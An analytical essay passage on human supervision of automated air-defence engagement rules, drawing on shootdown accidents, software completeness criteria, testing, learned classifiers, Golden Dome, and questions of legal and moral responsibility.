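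The operator who shot down the airliner had little time to catch a mistake. Bode and Watts cite a response time of as little as eight seconds for the Tor-M1, and an Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Switching to automatic mode would probably not have saved the airliner. Bode and Watts report that in that mode the system targets everything that does not identify itself as friendly, which would include an airliner.

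The procedure included a suitable safeguard, since an operator who could not reach the command centre was supposed to hold fire. The operator decided to shoot even though communications had failed. A launcher that physically needed a signal from the command centre would have prevented this, but it would have left the battery unable to fire if an enemy had cut its communications.

The misaligned radar explanation comes from Iran, whose forces shot down the airliner and whose officials at first denied that a missile was involved. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, but considered the official account incomplete. The misaligned radar is the best public explanation, but outsiders have not been able to verify it fully.

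### USS Gettysburg: the watch did not know what had failed

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second jet returning to the same carrier. The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had mistaken the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, for an anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had launched missiles and drones at the carrier group that night, sooner than the crew expected.

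The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had failed several times during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old information or did not match replies to the right tracks. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable and, according to Air Force Times, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift had changed while the jets were returning and the new operators had not learned of the fault.

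Those operators saw the jets labelled "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Because the IFF was broken, a missing reply was not evidence of hostility, but the crew could not allow for this without knowing about the fault. This is a clear error of omission, because the display did not show that the check had stopped working.

Other sources of information were also weak at the time. The ship had reduced its main radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had problems too. But the carrier was expecting its own jets, so the information needed to stop the shot existed elsewhere in the group.

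The crew of the first jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet, but did not fire at it.

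Investigators held the captain responsible. They wrote that his decision "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available", but they also found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Correct information was available, but the captain had not put it together in time.

Part of the reason was lack of practice. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident operating with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to direct. Its officers had not taken part in planning that day's strikes, and the captain told investigators he was surprised when strike aircraft took on air defence tasks. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for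 speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

The Navy then found that the IFF problem also affected other ships. It told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident and had started 15 training initiatives. Better software should make the IFF check more reliable. A prominent warning when IFF fails would also help, because the crew would know when to stop relying on it.

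### Is the supervision empty?

Bode and Watts argue that human control of air defence has in some cases become "meaningless". Engineers have automated one task after another, each for a sensible reason, until the operator is left to judge an engagement that is too fast and complex to follow. For real control, they say, an operator must understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and what the surrounding situation is. The operator must also be able to question the system's choice instead of simply trusting it, and to abort the engagement.

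All three accidents support part of this argument. The Vincennes crew misread the situation, the Tor-M1 operator had nothing to check his radar against, and the Gettysburg's watch did not know about a crucial weakness in its equipment. In each case a person gave the go-ahead, so an official could truthfully have said that humans were in control.

Bode and Watts also worry that if governments accept a person with six seconds and a stop button as adequate supervision of an air defence gun, they may come to accept the same for other weapons. They think better training is necessary but cannot solve the problem by itself. They want international law to set binding limits on weapon design.

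Accidents cannot show how often supervision fails, because an operator who stops a wrong engagement prevents the accident, and the case may never be reported publicly. Bode and Watts's six-second figure describes how quickly a weapon can respond. A crew that sees an aircraft approaching for several minutes may have much longer than that to judge it.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher and AI ethics adviser Jovana Davidovic gives the main argument on the other side, although she was not replying to Bode and Watts. She says that some systems, such as ship self-defence at superhuman speed, work worse with a person in the loop. If people want human approval for safety, it makes no sense to keep it where it causes more deaths. She sees no moral difference between choosing one target based on certain information and defining a class of targets in advance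 based on equally good information.

Davidovic thinks human judgement can enter earlier, as when an Aegis captain chooses which doctrine statements to activate. Bode and Watts think this is not enough, because control at the moment of use keeps the earlier decisions meaningful. The Tornado shot down in 2003 supports them, since the people who wrote Patriot's criteria could not see that particular aircraft. But the crew who approved the shot could not see it in any useful sense either.

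Davidovic also suspects that testing can produce an appearance of control. Suppose trial operators often reject a computer's correct recommendations because a misleading detail on the screen worries them. The developers remove the detail, and the operators now accept the recommendations. This makes the system more accurate in the trial, but it also makes it easier for operators to agree with the computer. If the detail would have warned an operator about some future input, the operator will no longer get that warning.

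Davidovic, like Bode and Watts, thinks that officials can mistake a person's presence for real control. They disagree about the remedy. Bode and Watts want to restore control at the moment of firing, while Davidovic would accept other safeguards where that control does not improve results, or in some cases would not use the system at all.

### What evidence would decide it

Whether a supervisor improves results depends on how many wrong gos they stop and how many right ones they lose. Let q be the share of the rule's gos that are right, c the share of wrong gos that a supervisor stops, and v the share of right gos that the supervisor wrongly vetoes or approves too late. As before, B is the benefit of a correct go and C the cost of a wrong one. Adding the supervisor is worthwhile if

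(1 − q)cC > qvB.

Suppose a supervisor stops half of the wrong gos and loses 5 per cent of the right ones. In peacetime, when perhaps only 1 per cent of gos are right, the supervisor improves results unless a right go does more than 990 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. In a war in which 99 per cent are right, the supervisor improves results only if a wrong go does at least about 10 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the missiles are so fast that approval always comes too late, the supervisor loses every right go (v = 1) and the factor rises to 198. These values are invented, but they show why Bode and Watts can be right about a quiet border and Davidovic about a ship facing a supersonic raid.

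Accident investigations cannot supply c or v. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" during the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have published a count of the wrong engagements crews stopped or the real threats they let through by hesitating.

A controlled trial could measure both. Researchers would randomly assign trained crews to approve each shot, watch with a veto, or let the system fire alone, and would give every crew the same recorded tracks. A few recordings would contain an error, such as a rotated radar picture or an IFF failure with no warning. The watches would have to be long and the errors rare, so that crews don't come to expect errors and start looking for them.

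Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many crews. A crew that has met one planted error will be suspicious for the rest of the trial, so the cleanest design gives each crew only one. Telling apart a group that catches 50 per cent of errors from one that catches 70 per cent then takes about 93 crews in each group, at the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. The expense is probably why psychologists have mostly used students. Armed forces could reduce the cost by adding hidden errors to exercises they already run, and by recording every veto and whether it was right.

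The results would probably vary with the time available. If crews given a minute caught most errors and lost few real threats, forces should keep human approval wherever they have a minute. If crews given six seconds caught almost none, the veto at that speed would be meaningless, as Bode and Watts claim, and removing it would make the weapon little less safe, as Davidovic's argument implies. The trial could not settle whether a force should then use the weapon automatically, restrict where it operates, or give it up, because that depends on how many wrong shots people will accept in return for the attacks it stops.

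## How can rules be designed and tested for inputs nobody foresaw?

Crews cannot reliably catch a rule's mistakes in a few seconds, so designers have to limit the harm a wrong output can do. Even without foreseeing a particular input, they can have the computer check whether data is missing, old or implausible, and they can restrict the places, times and targets for which the rule can return a "go". Each of these measures takes time or lets some real threats through.

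### A defined response to every input

Engineers who write software for spacecraft, aircraft and factories have the same problem, because a requirement they forget can cause an accident even if the programmers make no mistakes. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding such gaps before anyone writes the program. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) puts the original number of criteria at 26 and explains how Leveson later extended them.

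The central requirement is that the software has a defined response to every possible input, whatever state it is in, such as starting up or running normally. It also needs a response for when no input arrives within a set time (a timeout). University of Washington's *Whence formulae?*, a teaching slide on the criteria, adds that the behaviour must be deterministic, so one input cannot call for two different responses. If G is the condition for a go and N the condition for a no-go, then

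G or N must always be true, and

G and N must never both be true.

The ship-defence rule from earlier breaks the first requirement when a field can be blank, because neither G nor N is true in 15 of the 81 possible combinations. Sanders's sample rules for missile defence break the second, because two sources with a complete track meet the conditions for both "Shoot" and "Don't Shoot".

According to Leveson, engineers have used the criteria as checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of the space station, and found them very useful but hard to apply in that form. She reports that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported the criteria, but does not give the number of errors found. The criteria did expose a flaw in one of her own specifications.

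Some of the criteria require designers to write down what they assume about the software's surroundings and what should happen if an assumption fails. This could have helped at Dhahran in 1991. Patriot's designers assumed that a battery would run for only a few hours, so the software could have warned the crew when a battery had run for longer. Nobody would have needed to know about the clock error, and restarting the system would have taken at most 90 seconds.

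The criteria cannot help a rule distinguish between two objects whose tracks have identical fields, because the rule's output depends only on those fields. The computer had a defined response to the speed, course and unanswered IFF query of the Tornado shot down in 2003, so its designers could have filled in every cell of a decision table without finding the problem. Leveson acknowledges that the criteria do not guarantee that designers have specified every assumption about the environment.

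A complete table may discourage people from looking further. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they relied on it and overlooked what it left out, as experts also did.

### What each measure costs

Leveson demonstrates many of the measures on an altitude switch, which turns on other equipment when an aircraft descends through 2,000 feet. The switch takes readings from three altimeters and treats a digital reading as obsolete if no new message arrives within 2 seconds.

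A ship's radar may need a longer limit on the age of its tracks. Suppose it sweeps the sky every 4 seconds and misses an object on one sweep in ten. If tracks expire after 5 seconds, one missed sweep is enough to blank a track. If they expire after 9 seconds, the radar has to miss twice in a row, which happens about one time in a hundred. But a missile at 600 metres per second flies 5.4 kilometres in 9 seconds, so the longer limit allows decisions based on a badly outdated position.

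The computer should also reject implausible values instead of correcting them. The altitude switch treats any digital reading above 2,500 feet as 2,500, which is harmless because both are above its threshold. In air defence, the same kind of correction could turn an impossible speed of 9,000 metres per second into a believable 1,500 and produce a go. But a new missile might be faster than the designers thought possible, so an implausible speed should count as a blank, not as proof that the object is harmless.

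After a restart or an interruption, Leveson's method sets everything the software had inferred about the outside world to "unknown", because the world may have changed in the meantime. A similar precaution might have saved Flight 752 in 2020, if Iran's explanation is right that the crew moved their radar and did not realign it. Software could have marked every direction as unknown after the move until somebody checked the radar against a landmark, though the battery would have had no automatic protection during that time.

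When a field is blank, the rule can give a third output, "unknown, refer to a human". An officer then needs 10 or 15 seconds for each track, and blanks tend to arrive together. If jamming removes the IFF field from 40 tracks at once, the officer needs nearly 7 minutes to review them, even at 10 seconds each. An enemy who knows this can use jamming to overload the officer.

Referring only doubtful cases to people keeps their workload down. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a system that does this for security alerts on college computer networks. Its fixed rules can trigger an automatic block for high-risk alerts, while medium-risk ones wait for an administrator and low-risk ones go on a watch list. The software also checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time immediately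 before it acts. The equivalent on a ship would be another IFF query just before launch, which might identify a friendly aircraft whose first reply was lost.

The rule needs a default for when the officer does not answer in time, and the right default depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose 30 per cent of unidentified tracks of a certain kind are hostile. A go is then the better default only if stopping an attack does more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much good as a wrong shot does harm. A no-go default lets every hostile track in the group through unless another defence stops it. Leveson's altitude switch defaults to acting. If the equipment's status is unknown, the switch turns it on again, because a needless command does little harm.

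Limits on area, time and target type reduce every kind of wrong "go" decision, including those with causes nobody has imagined. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks and is applied to 500 of them a day, a system in automatic mode would fire at one about every two days. If the crew uses that mode for only one hour a day, this falls to about once in 48 days, and if they also restrict it to a sector with a tenth of the traffic, to about once in 480. However, an attack at another hour or from another direction would get no automatic response. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI decision support, advises commanders to set such limits for learned systems too, and to ensure they can withdraw a system when conditions change.

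Permission to fire automatically can also be set to expire. If it had lapsed before an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, the order would have prepared them without making them fire at the US Navy F/A-18. The danger is that crews forget to renew the permission and lose cover until they notice. If they have to renew it every 30 minutes, forget once in a hundred times and take a minute to notice, they lose cover for only about 0.03 per cent of the time. However, people are most likely to forget when they are busy, which may be when an attack is starting. An audible warning before the permission expires would help.

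Individual commands need a time limit as well. Leveson recommends that designers state how long a delayed command stays valid and which command reverses it. A crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but some commands, such as firing a gun, cannot be reversed.

A stop control is simple to add, but its designers must also decide what happens when somebody releases it. If a pilot blocks Leveson's altitude switch while the aircraft descends past 2,000 feet, releasing the block does not turn the equipment on. The aircraft must first climb back above 2,000 feet and descend past it again. This prevents an old trigger from taking effect later, which is what happened when the launchers became ready in 2003. But a missile that comes within range during a block will not go back out and cross the limit again, so an air defence system that copied the switch exactly would ignore it even after the block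 was released. Referring all waiting tracks to an officer would be safer, though each would take 10 or 15 seconds.

### Testing outside the design envelope

If a rule never wrongly returns "go" on 300,000 harmless tracks, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 100,000, but only for similar tracks. If they recorded all the tracks over the open sea, they learn little about how often the rule would err near a crowded airport.

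Testers therefore need inputs that the designers did not plan for. They can blank out fields, delay messages, run the system for a week without a restart, or replay the conditions of past accidents. They can also change something that should make no difference and see whether the output changes. A tailwind does not make an airliner dangerous, so if adding a tailwind of 65 metres per second to its speed turns a no-go into a go, the testers have found a fault without having to predict it. Rotating the whole radar picture should also not change how the system identifies any aircraft.

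Testers who did not write the rule can help because they are less likely to share its designers' assumptions. Huynh and colleagues report that their rules gave the expected answer in all 30 cases at or near a threshold. They add that this shows only that the software follows its decision table, not that the thresholds are the best ones.

Such tests are slow and expensive, especially with real aircraft, and they need computers separate from the live system, as NORAD learned in 1979. Testing can also lead designers to narrow a rule so much that it misses attacks, so a test set should include unusual real threats as well as unusual harmless objects. Testers should record all the conditions in which the rule failed, because crews need to know them and lawyers who review a new weapon will ask about them.

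### The ship-defence rule rewritten

The original rule returned a "go" if a track had no friendly IFF reply, was closing, was faster than 300 metres per second and was less than 20 kilometres away. A revised version, with invented limits, could work as follows.

1. Treat any value that is more than 5 seconds old or outside its plausible range as blank.
2. Count IFF silence as "no reply" only after two queries, and only if a known friendly aircraft has answered the ship within the past five minutes. Otherwise treat it as blank.
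3. Count the speed condition as met above 350 metres per second and failed below 250. Treat anything in between as blank.
4. Give a no-go if any condition has failed.
5. Give a go if all four conditions hold, the track is in the sector the captain has activated, the 30-minute permission is still valid, and nobody has pressed stop.
6. Refer every other track to an officer. If no answer comes in time, give a no-go, unless the captain has confirmed a missile attack and changed the default.

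The table shows the four original tracks, rerun in the active sector, and three variations. The time to decide assumes, as in the earlier time budget, that an interceptor needs 5 seconds to meet the object 5 kilometres from the ship.

| Track | Original rule | Revised rule | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missile, 600 m/s at 15 km | Go | Go | 12 s |
| B: friendly fighter that replies, 320 m/s at 12 km | No-go | No-go | Not needed |
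| C: airliner, 240 m/s at 18 km | No-go | No-go | Not needed |
| D: aircraft not yet queried, 420 m/s at 9 km | Depends on the default | Refer | 4.5 s |
| C with a tailwind, 305 m/s | Go | Refer | 38 s |
| B with a dead transponder | Go | Refer | 17 s |
| B with a dead transponder, 380 m/s | Go | Go | 13 s |

The revised rule no longer fires automatically at the airliner with a tailwind or at the slower silent fighter, and in both cases an officer has more than 15 seconds to decide. However, missiles travelling between 300 and 350 metres per second, which used to get an immediate go, now need an officer's approval. If several missiles at 340 metres per second cross the 20-kilometre limit together, the officer has 39 seconds, enough to approve three of them at 10 seconds each.

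Track D is harder. An officer who needs 10 seconds cannot answer in 4.5, so the default applies. If the radar had followed the aircraft from 20 kilometres, the rule would have referred it at that distance, leaving the officer about 31 seconds to decide. The third output is therefore much more useful when the computer refers a track early.

If permission to fire had expired, the computer would refer the missile on track A for approval instead of firing, and an approval that took 15 seconds would come too late.

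The revised rule still gives a go for the silent fighter flying at 380 metres per second, because the fighter's fields match those of a missile. It also gives a no-go for a missile at 240 metres per second, because the missile's fields match those of the airliner. Moving the limits would only change which objects the rule misclassifies. To tell them apart, the ship needs another kind of evidence, such as a flight plan or a camera image.

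### Do learned models do better?

A learned model can use evidence that nobody knows how to write as a rule. If trained on many radar tracks of fighters and missiles, it might distinguish a Tornado fighter from a missile by small differences in how they fly. It may also handle cases that fall between its examples better than a fixed rule, which can change its output when a speed rises from 299 to 301.

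A trained model is harder to inspect and repair than written rules. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF board could identify the classification criteria that were too broad and recommend narrowing them. Engineers can retrain a model on new examples, but they have to test it again because they cannot read its parameters to check that they have fixed one error without causing another.

Like a rule, a learned model can fail without warning on unfamiliar data. Probasco and colleagues point out that models which had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston might not work well in Germany or Russia. Armed forces face a difficulty beyond those in these civilian examples, because enemies hide their most valuable weapons, so there may be few examples to train on.

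Simulated examples can fill some of the gaps in real data. Probasco and colleagues consider simulation more reliable for missiles and aircraft than for human decisions, because engineers understand the physics involved. Simulation is therefore more likely to help a model that classifies flight paths than one that predicts an enemy commander's intentions.

The model's own confidence is a poor warning that an object is unfamiliar. Many classifiers convert their internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax function,

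Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

which makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one. Suppose a model knows only missiles, fighters and airliners, and gives a party balloon scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax then reports a 94 per cent probability that the balloon is a missile. None of the three answers is right, but the formula has no place for "something else". Designers can add a separate check for how far an input lies from the training data, but they still have to choose its threshold.

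Huynh and colleagues tested a system of fixed rules and stored reference texts with and without a small language model that wrote advice about each alert. Without the model, the system met every automatic scoring criterion in all 30 runs. With the model, it did so in 18 of 30 runs, needed correction by other software in every run, and took an average of about 38 seconds longer. That delay would use up all the time available to respond to a supersonic missile.

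This is weak evidence against learned models in general. The test used ten invented cases, each run three times, all of a kind the rules already covered, and the scoring measured whether the output had the required form and content. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary computer. A specialised radar classifier could be much faster. But the result supports using rules alone for familiar cases, as Huynh and colleagues recommend, and keeping the model for alerts that need more interpretation.

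A ship could also combine the two by letting a learned classifier turn a go into a referral, but never a no-go into a go. If the classifier recognised 90 per cent of friendly aircraft and mistook 2 per cent of missiles for friendly aircraft, it would hold back nine in ten shots at friendly aircraft and delay one in fifty shots at missiles. On unfamiliar data it could delay more shots at missiles than expected, but it could not add any wrong shots.

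### Fuzzy rules that decide when people check

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College reverse these roles. They propose that a learned model find targets and that fixed rules determine how closely people check its work. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst had to inspect every detection, targets would move or attack while waiting in the queue.

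Their controller takes two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the model's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a knob. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Nine if-then rules cover the combinations. For instance, they set human involvement to the maximum when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and to the minimum when both are high.

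Four of the nine rules apply in the example, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller gives minimum involvement a value of 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1, then averages the results. If the four rules called for moderate, moderate, minimum and maximum involvement, the average would be

0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5.

An average below 0.25 means minimum human involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate. At the maximum level, a person checks the output of every step. At the moderate level, people step in when the model's confidence or the estimated risk to friendly forces and civilians fails a strict test. At the minimum level, software performs every step except the last, in which an officer decides whether to fire.

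Fuzzy logic avoids sudden changes when an input crosses a threshold, but this design brings them back in its last step, where an average of 0.74 gives moderate involvement and 0.76 gives maximum. The rules are still easy to read, and a force could test them on thousands of input combinations in advance.

The larger weakness is the controller's reliance on the confidence score. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes when inputs differ from their training data, yet the controller reduces human checking when the score is high. If the model is 94 per cent confident that a balloon is a missile and the commander accepts a lot of risk, nobody checks the identification until the final officer sees it. The controller also cannot help with a target the model misses, so Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check the raw images. Their design allows the controller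 to take further inputs, and a measure of how unfamiliar an image is would be useful.

The final approval could itself become a bottleneck. If an officer takes one minute per target, 1,000 targets take nearly 17 hours. Lowrance and colleagues suggest sharing the decisions among several officers and headquarters. They had not tested the controller, and they propose experiments on whether it saves time safely. They also suggest that a learned system might later replace the fuzzy rules, but that would remove the design's main advantage, which is that a commander can read why the controller required a check.

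### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with sensors and interceptors in orbit, would vary how much humans are involved on a much larger scale. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said on 14 September 2026 that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates.

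Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this describes "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who judges that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what happens if an enemy learns how to move the slider. They support Golden Dome and want the government to commission the missing decision software, which would bring work to its contractors, but their questions are still sound.

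One proposal is to use Israel's civil alerts as a model, because people wrote the rules for them in advance and rehearsed those rules against thousands of launches. The alerts are a useful model for how to prepare rules but not for how much to automate, since a mistaken siren does far less harm than a mistaken interception.

The government has begun to test Golden Dome's software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one in June at White Sands in New Mexico, examined command and control and new links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said, "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success". That is the right aim for testing a system under conditions it was not designed for. Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) reports two successful major tests,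 but officials have published too little for outsiders to judge what would have counted as failure. Larger tests depend on funding for 2027.

Public reports, including later ones, do not seem to name who may raise the level of automation, though secret plans may do so. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reported in October that officials still had to settle the roles of the three main operations centres and had scheduled a planning session for late that month. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, from November, describes a first stage built largely from existing systems to deter a limited attack, and adds that a spokesperson declined to give more detail for security reasons.

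According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD argued for an automated network that can respond in milliseconds. No person can approve a shot that quickly, so people would have to make their decision earlier, when they choose the level of automation.

If software raised the level of automation by itself, it would be applying another go/no-go rule, which false data could trigger. A false report of 200 missiles, like the one at NORAD in 1979, might both switch the system to automatic and give it targets. To prevent this common-cause failure, a named officer could make the change using evidence from sensors that do not feed the firing rule. The officer's permission could cover only ballistic missiles and expire after an hour unless renewed.

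If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, there may be time to spend a minute on this decision. A minute's delay would matter much more for an orbital interceptor meant to hit a missile during the short time its motor is burning. Commanders would probably have to permit such shots before any launch, when they know least about the attack.

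## Who is responsible for an automatic decision, and can it be explained?

When commanders decide before an attack begins that a weapon may fire, nobody decides on the particular shot. Responsibility for that shot falls on the people, usually several, who made the earlier decisions.

### The people behind one shot

Suppose the ship, following the revised defence rule, shoots down the friendly fighter with the dead transponder because the fighter was closing at 380 metres per second and did not answer. At least five people contributed to the shootdown.

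| Person | What they did | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Wrote the conditions and limits | Some friendly fighters fly this fast | Years before |
| Approving official | Accepted the tests and the legal review | How often the rule erred in trials | Months before |
| Officer who loaded the rule | Made it active on this ship | The likely threats in the area | Days before |
| Captain | Chose automatic mode and the sector | Which friendly aircraft were due back | Minutes before |
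| Operator | Did not press stop | A fast, silent track was closing | Seconds before |

When a Patriot battery in automatic mode destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, the people involved ranged from the engineers who had adapted the logic of Safeguard to the tactical director who thought he was only readying launchers. The engineers had years to think but knew nothing about this aircraft, and the operator who could see its track had only seconds. A mechanic may also have missed the transponder fault, and a planner may have routed the fighter through the sector.

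### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then does harm, nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

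Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would be to blame. The programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do, and may have warned its users about that. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

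Neither argument fits a fixed rule well. The rule does not change in use, and anyone who has the rule and the track's fields can work out the output. The engineer in the table can know that the rule will fire at any silent, closing aircraft above 350 metres per second in the active sector. She cannot know which aircraft will be there, but we hold a soldier responsible for laying a mine even though he does not know who will step on it.

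The approving official can also know roughly how many mistakes to expect. If a rule wrongly flags one friendly flight in 100,000 and a war involves 41,000 flights, the chance of at least one wrong go is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^41,000 ≈ 34%.

The error rate is invented, and the number of flights is about that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official who approves the rule knowing this figure has accepted a one-in-three chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft. He may have good reasons, but he cannot say the accident was unforeseeable.

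Unforeseen inputs are harder, because nobody can estimate their rate. In several of the accidents described earlier, however, somebody did have the missing fact. The Patriot Project Office had the Israeli measurements of the drifting range gate before the Scud hit Dhahran, and American forces knew from exercises that encrypted IFF often failed. The crews acting on the displays lacked this information or had no way to use it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this general difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find one who contributed enough to be blamed. For fixed rules this seems a more serious problem than Matthias's gap, but it has a more ordinary remedy, which is making one person responsible for collecting reports of a rule's faults and passing them to the crews.

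Matthias's argument applies best to a model that keeps learning in service. It applies less well to one whose parameters no longer change, though its makers may still be unable to predict which aircraft it will misjudge.

### Blame on the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even with little real control, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

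Cases from air defence give her claim mixed support. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the Tor-M1 unit that shot down Flight 752 to at least ten years in prison, and nine others to between one and three years. This resembles a crumple zone, but whoever fired had also broken an order to hold fire when communications failed. Investigators held the captain of the USS Gettysburg responsible for shooting down an American jet in 2024, although his ship's IFF was faulty. But navies hold captains responsible for almost everything their ships do, and the investigation that Seck describes also criticised the training and equipment.

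By contrast, the Pentagon disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655, and the captain of the USS Vincennes later received a medal for his service. After the loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003, the board of inquiry focused its criticism on Patriot's classification criteria, the missing codes and the aircraft's transponder rather than on the people who fired.

The Tornado inquiry could do this partly because the criteria were written down. An investigator who can show that a criterion was too broad has an alternative to blaming the operator. With a learned model, the investigator may be able to show only that the output was wrong and that a person accepted it, which would make Elish's outcome more likely.

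### Does command responsibility already cover it?

Some writers reply that armed forces already know how to assign responsibility for decisions made in advance. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that someone is responsible for an engagement even when no person takes part in it, because people programmed the weapon and decided to use it. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), proposed sharing responsibility among the officers and civilians who set the conditions in which a weapon acts.

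In international criminal law, "command responsibility" makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. This doctrine does not fit a computer, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A captain who switches on a rule is better compared with an officer who orders an artillery barrage, and is responsible for his own decision.

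The reply is largely convincing for a fixed rule. The captain in the table knew that friendly fighters were due back and could have narrowed the sector or chosen semi-automatic mode. But criminal courts would seldom hear such cases, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and most of the accidents described earlier were honest mistakes. Military discipline can deal with negligence. A state can also pay compensation without finding an individual at fault, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655 without accepting legal liability.

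The reply is weaker when commanders cannot tell what they have switched on. Aegis's own developers found it hard to predict what the system would do if left alone, because its behavior depends on every active statement. A navy that means to hold a captain responsible for the settings should give him a plain list of the conditions in which the rule has failed and a way to preview which tracks on his screen the system would fire at.

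### What the law requires of a rule

An automatic gun that uses only fixed rules can count as an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such weapons may attack based on sensor data and target characteristics that people defined beforehand, and that not all of them use artificial intelligence. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already applies to these weapons. Its main duties for an attacker are distinction, proportionality and precaution.

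Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), forces should presume, in case of doubt, that people are civilians and that ordinarily civilian objects are not military ones. By the same reasoning, if an unidentified track could be an airliner, a blank field should move a go/no-go rule towards a no-go or a referral to an officer. A rule that counts an unanswered IFF query as a sign of hostility moves towards a go instead.

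Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. A go/no-go rule cannot weigh these, but people can weigh them beforehand for a whole class of cases. When a gun shoots at missiles over the open sea, the balance hardly changes from one shot to the next. Over a city, it depends on where debris would fall and how many people are outside, so an earlier judgement may no longer be right.

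Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if they find it is unlawful. What is feasible depends on the time available. A ship facing a supersonic missile may have time only for a second IFF query. If a silent aircraft is still several minutes away, the crew can call other ships, check flight schedules or send a fighter to look. The same automatic setting could therefore be lawful when used against the missile but hard to justify when used against the aircraft.

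These duties protect civilians and certain others, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers, but not a force's own pilots in combat. They would apply if a battery shot down an airliner. When a battery destroys a friendly fighter by mistake, the questions are usually about discipline, safety and competence instead.

### Reviewing a weapon before its use

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

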